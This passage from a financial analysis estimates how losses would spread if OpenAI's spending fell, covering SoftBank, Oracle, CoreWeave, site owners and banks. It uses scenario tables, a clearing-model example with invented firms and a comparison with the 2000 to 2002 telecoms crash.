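| SoftBank: LTV | 19.6% | 18.6% | 20.6% |
| SoftBank: LTV if Arm's shares also halve | 28.7% | 26.7% | 31.1% |
| SoftBank: sudden demand for cash | $10 billion | None | $10 billion |
| Oracle: earnings lost over two years | None | $11.7 billion to $31.5 billion | $17.5 billion to $47.3 billion |
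| Oracle: debt divided by earnings, fiscal 2028 | 4.4 | 4.9 to 5.8 | 5.1 to 6.9 |
| CoreWeave: revenue lost over two years | None | $1.0 billion to $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion |
| SB Energy: Milam County rent lost over two years | None | $0.4 billion to $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion to $1.8 billion |
| Owners of Oracle's sites | Rent continues | Rent continues | Rent continues, but refinancing needs $6 billion to $11 billion of new equity |
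| Banks: loss if they sold their $56 billion of loans for three sites | Up to $6.5 billion, as in November | $8.4 billion | $14 billion |

The refinancing figure applies the earlier landlord example to about $63 billion of bank loans. At 9 percent, that landlord had to put in cash equal to about 10 percent of its debt if the building opened on time and 17 percent if it opened a year late. The figure is a rough estimate because the real sites may earn more or less rent per dollar of debt. If the owners refused to put in the money, the banks would have to wait longer to be repaid.

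A lower valuation alone would hurt SoftBank and hardly anyone else. After paying OpenAI in October and repaying the OpenAI-linked loan, SoftBank would have about $12 billion left from its September cash and unused credit lines. That is a little more than the two years of bond repayments in its last published schedule. It could not make another large investment without borrowing.

Oracle's ratio rises above S&P's limit of 4.5 in both scenarios with smaller orders, even if Oracle finds other customers for all the space. CoreWeave would probably need new terms from its lenders long before Oracle did because its interest bill is so large, even though its line looks harmless beside Oracle's.

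Lenders to the Milam County site could be the first to go unpaid. OpenAI rents the site directly from SB Energy, without the backing of Oracle's credit rating or Nvidia's guarantee. If SB Energy borrowed 80 percent of the site's cost at 8 percent, it would owe about $1.2 billion a year, which two-thirds of OpenAI's rent would just about cover. If OpenAI paid only half its rent, SB Energy would fall about $300 million short each year, and SoftBank might feel obliged to make up the difference to protect its investment.

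These results use September's prices as the baseline. SoftBank's LTV had probably passed 25 percent by late November, so the row with Arm's share price halved is a better guide to December.

### Counting one data centre once

Claims on one building can add up to far more than it cost, as the invented landlord's hall shows. The hall cost $200 million. Lab's five-year contract with Cloud is worth $350 million, Cloud's 15-year lease comes to $375 million, the landlord owes $160 million, and the bank records that same $160 million as an asset. These last four figures add up to more than $1 billion of "exposure" to a $200 million building. When Cloud failed, the loss on the hall was $80 million.

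Tracing the cash from a single event avoids double counting. Each firm's loss is the income it does not receive minus the bills it stops paying. In the scenarios, Oracle loses income but keeps paying rent, so it takes the whole loss and the site owners lose nothing. If Oracle withheld $5 billion of rent, that much of the loss would shift to the owners.

The scenario table has no grand total because the losses differ in kind and partly overlap. SoftBank's $65.8 billion is a fall in the value of its OpenAI shares, while Oracle's $47.3 billion is income it would not receive. Every dollar that OpenAI does not pay Oracle stays in OpenAI and supports the value of SoftBank's stake. SoftBank also controls SB Energy, so part of any loss at Milam County is SoftBank's and belongs in only one row.

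Official totals need the same care because they cover different things. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of purchase contracts, guarantees and leases that have not begun at seven technology companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). The European Central Bank counted over $4 trillion off the balance sheets of eight companies, including Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The Bank of England also counted more than $4 trillion, but its figure includes ordinary debt (Morningstar, 2026, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*).

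Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Fed's total from company filings and got $3.18 trillion: $1.14 trillion of leases, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion of guarantees for other companies, counted at their maximum. None of these figures is an estimate of losses. The payments are due over decades, and the total does not discount them. For Meta's Louisiana campus, the total includes both the rent and a guarantee of the same buildings' value.

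The rebuilt total excludes OpenAI's commitments to Oracle because OpenAI is not one of the seven companies, but it includes the leases Oracle signed to meet its obligations under the deal. Those leases make up nearly a quarter of the $1.14 trillion. Including Nvidia's guarantee at the Ohio campus, which came seven weeks after the date of the Fed's chart, guarantees reach $220 billion, about 7 percent of the total.

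### How a clearing model divides a shortfall

Cash is hard to trace by hand when firms owe each other money in a loop. For example, OpenAI pays SB Energy rent, and SB Energy has promised to buy OpenAI's software, so what each can pay depends on what the other pays. Eisenberg and Noe's *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001) shows how to calculate all the payments at the same time.

Their model has three rules, which *Clearing Payment Vector* sets out in plain terms. No firm pays more than it has. Shareholders get nothing until the firm has paid its debts in full. A firm that cannot pay in full pays all its creditors the same fraction of what it owes them. In symbols,

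payment = the smaller of (total owed) and (own cash + payments received from the others)

Eisenberg and Noe proved that a set of payments satisfying these rules always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one.

This example uses the same invented companies, with new figures for a single day. Lab owes Cloud $60 million and the landlord $20 million. Cloud owes the landlord $50 million and has $10 million in cash. The landlord owes Lab $10 million for software and has no cash. Lab expected $80 million from its customers but receives only $30 million.

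1. Assume at first that everyone else pays in full. Lab has $30 million plus the landlord's $10 million, or $40 million, to cover debts of $80 million. It pays half of each bill, so Cloud gets $30 million and the landlord $10 million.
2. Cloud has $10 million of its own and $30 million from Lab. It owes $50 million, so it hands the landlord all $40 million.
3. The landlord has received $50 million and can pay Lab its $10 million. That matches the assumption in the first step, so the calculation ends.

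| $ million | Lab | Cloud | Landlord | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owes the others | 80 | 50 | 10 | |
| Left over if customers pay 80 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Pays if customers pay 30 | 40 | 40 | 10 | |
| Left over if customers pay 30 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Loss | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

The three losses add up to $50 million, the amount Lab's customers did not pay. Adding every shortfall along the chain gives $100 million: $50 million at Lab, $30 million that Cloud did not receive, and $20 million that the landlord did not receive from Lab and Cloud. If the landlord owed a bank up to $40 million that day, the bank would still be paid in full. If the landlord owed more, it could not pay Lab in full, Lab would then pay Cloud less, and the calculation would need further rounds.

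As a rough estimate, if OpenAI applied the same rule to its real suppliers and spread a shortfall in proportion to the size of its cloud contracts, Oracle would lose about $42 billion of every $100 billion, Microsoft $35 billion, Amazon $19 billion and CoreWeave $3 billion. Microsoft and Amazon could absorb their shares, but CoreWeave's would exceed a year's interest on its debt.

The real division would be less even, because the contracts run for different periods and OpenAI would probably first pay the supplier whose machines it needed most. The model also treats every debt as due at once, while Oracle's rent is spread over 17 years. It leaves out legal costs and forced sales, so it tends to understate the damage in a crisis. It counts SoftBank's stake only as what remains after OpenAI has paid its creditors, which would be nothing in a default.

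### Would the losses stay with a few firms?

The losses might stay contained because shareholders would lose money before lenders. SoftBank's shareholders would absorb the fall in OpenAI's value, and Oracle's would absorb the smaller orders. Site owners would still collect rent from Oracle, and their equity would protect their banks. Oracle renewed old chip contracts this summer at prices 20 percent higher, and OpenAI seems to be losing customers to rivals that also need machines. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have the money to rent the machines OpenAI gives up. Nvidia and others have guaranteed some weaker projects, so the strongest companies would take losses that might otherwise reach a bank.

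The opposing argument is that losses could spread through the chain even if OpenAI never missed a payment. Another downgrade of Oracle could force some funds to sell its bonds. The banks that lend to Oracle's landlords also lend to SoftBank, so a loss on one would make them warier of the other. Builders order equipment for expected growth, so if OpenAI's needs merely stopped growing, the next campus would be unnecessary and the orders for its turbines, chips and steel would disappear all at once. Chip makers' shares, including Arm's, would fall, and SoftBank would be selling into a falling market. Other AI companies would face the same doubts and be slow to rent the spare machines.

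Official analysis from the first half of 2026 mostly supports the view that the risks are contained, with warnings. The BIS judged in January that the risks to financial stability appeared moderate. In its April stability report, the IMF (2026) compared 73 companies in the AI business and found no serious weakness in the balance sheets of the core firms, though power companies and data-centre operators looked weaker. It expected the largest cloud companies, among which it counted Oracle, to account for 70 percent of a projected $3.4 trillion of AI investment through 2029. It considered the risks to financial stability contained.

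The same IMF report has the best evidence that trouble at one company could spread. Its staff studied seven listed firms that invest in AI companies and sell to them, including Oracle, Microsoft and Nvidia. After removing the effect of the wider stock market, they found that the firms' shares had moved together more closely since the third quarter of 2025. They attributed 7 points of the roughly 12-point gain in these shares between September and December 2025 to this closer movement. That estimate comes from a rising market and does not cover SoftBank or CoreWeave. The IMF warned that the closer movement could also magnify a fall if a shock hit a single firm, but it did not put a dollar figure on one firm's failure.

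By summer the warnings were stronger. The BIS said in its annual report in June that disappointing returns could lead to a sudden withdrawal of financing and a "protracted investment bust", according to Fortune. At the ECB's forum in Portugal, Tobias Adrian, who heads the IMF's markets department, worried that the companies and their investors were both using borrowed money, ChannelNews reported. Investors who have borrowed to buy AI shares or bonds may have to sell them when prices drop, even if the companies are sound.

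The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and the utilities that serve them, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). A 10 percent loss on all of it would be about $100 billion. That would be a severe loss rate, because much of the lending is to very strong companies. In its 2025 stress test, the Fed applied hypothetical losses of about $550 billion to 22 large banks, and all of them stayed above their minimum capital. A real slump would cause other losses at the same time, but the AI loans alone do not look large enough to make the banks fail.

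That figure may miss part of the risk. The Chicago Fed limited its 2026 study to banks' direct lending because indirect lending, such as a loan to a credit fund that lends to a data centre, is hard to measure. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concluded that a correction in AI assets would not cause large direct losses at euro-area banks, but that losses could reach them through funds and insurers.

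High-yield bond funds, life insurers and other private lenders hold the riskier pieces of data-centre debt. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) reported that BIS researchers saw the links between these lenders and the big technology companies growing stronger. Business development companies, American funds that lend to mid-sized firms and often sell shares to small investors, are the most likely to face a rush of withdrawals. The IMF estimated that under a moderate shock, with withdrawals capped at 5 percent a quarter, some of them would use up their spare cash in five to seven quarters. That is slower than a bank run, but a severe shock would shorten it.

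These funds' software loans may also unintentionally hedge their data-centre debt. The funds have lent about $115 billion to software companies, according to *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), a BIS study, and investors fear that AI will replace some of those companies' products. If AI disappointed, the data-centre debt would lose value, but the software loans might gain. The study also found that a few large funds lend to the same borrowers, but that low leverage and secured loans may limit the damage.

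Markets had a partial test in November, when the companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week. Hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but the Bank of England found little effect on other markets. Morningstar reports that the bank still thinks the growth of AI borrowing has made trouble more likely to spread from one market to another. In a worse shock, the bank expects investors with losses on shares to sell government bonds. November's fall was also too short to show what happens when site owners and SoftBank have to refinance in a market that stays bad.

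According to the ECB, if earnings disappointed, the leases and contracts that companies now keep off their balance sheets would appear there year by year, and their debt ratios and credit ratings would worsen. Oracle is the most likely of the large companies to suffer from this because its leases are so large relative to its size.

Recent research on individual companies is less helpful than the official reports. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists deals one by one. Oracle, for instance, has invested in the AI developer Cohere and rents computing power to it, while AMD works with Cohere and sells chips to Oracle. A loss at Cohere could therefore hurt Oracle as both investor and supplier. A stress test also needs each contract's amount and cancellation terms, which companies rarely publish. The Fed can require such details from banks, and its staff have begun to model AI scenarios,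 including one in which AI disappoints, Lichtenberg reports.

On this evidence, if only OpenAI lost business, the damage would probably be limited to SoftBank, Oracle, CoreWeave and their closest lenders. Wider damage becomes much more likely if the other big buyers of computing cut back too. Halving OpenAI's spending would remove roughly $100 billion a year from 2028, a sizeable part of the AI boom but not most of it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft therefore matter more to lenders as a whole than OpenAI does.

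### The telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002

By 2000 Lucent, an American telephone-equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion of loans and guarantees. It set aside roughly $3.5 billion for bad debts over the next two financial years, and its yearly sales fell by more than half. The lost sales hurt Lucent far more than the bad loans did. The same could happen to Nvidia, because a slump that triggered its guarantee in Ohio would also reduce its chip sales everywhere else.

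In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of its customers, the wireless carrier Winstar. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Courts later made Lucent give back $188 million that Winstar had repaid a few months before the bankruptcy, because Lucent had used its influence over Winstar to get the money. A supplier that finances a customer may therefore have to return loan repayments if the customer later goes bankrupt.

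Credit ratings gave lenders little warning of WorldCom's collapse. The large American telecom company had an investment-grade rating until May 2002 and filed for bankruptcy that July. Accounting fraud made its collapse unusually fast, so it is an imperfect guide to Oracle, but it shows how little time a lender may have after a company's rating falls.

Shareholders and bondholders took most of the losses in the telecoms bust. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2002 that telecoms companies worldwide had borrowed more than $1 trillion between 1998 and 2001, and that no major American financial institution had failed as a result. That borrowing was close in size to the $1.1 trillion of public debt that the Fed now links to advanced computing, so the episode supports the case that losses on AI debt could also be contained.

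Some differences from the telecoms borrowing make today's look safer, and others make it look riskier. Many of the telecoms borrowers were new companies with few customers, while today's largest buyers paid for most of their building from their own cash until this year. AI machines are also busy as soon as they are switched on, whereas carriers laid fibre-optic cable years before anyone needed it. But unused cable was still good a decade later, and chips that stand idle for five years are nearly worthless. Oracle also depends heavily on one customer, while the telecoms losses came from dozens of carriers over about two years.

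Greenspan attributed the calm partly to new financial contracts that had spread the telecoms losses among many investors. Six years later, similar contracts left banks unsure who held the losses on American mortgages, and they stopped lending to one another. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, raised the same worry about AI debt in November 2026, warning that sell-offs can get worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".
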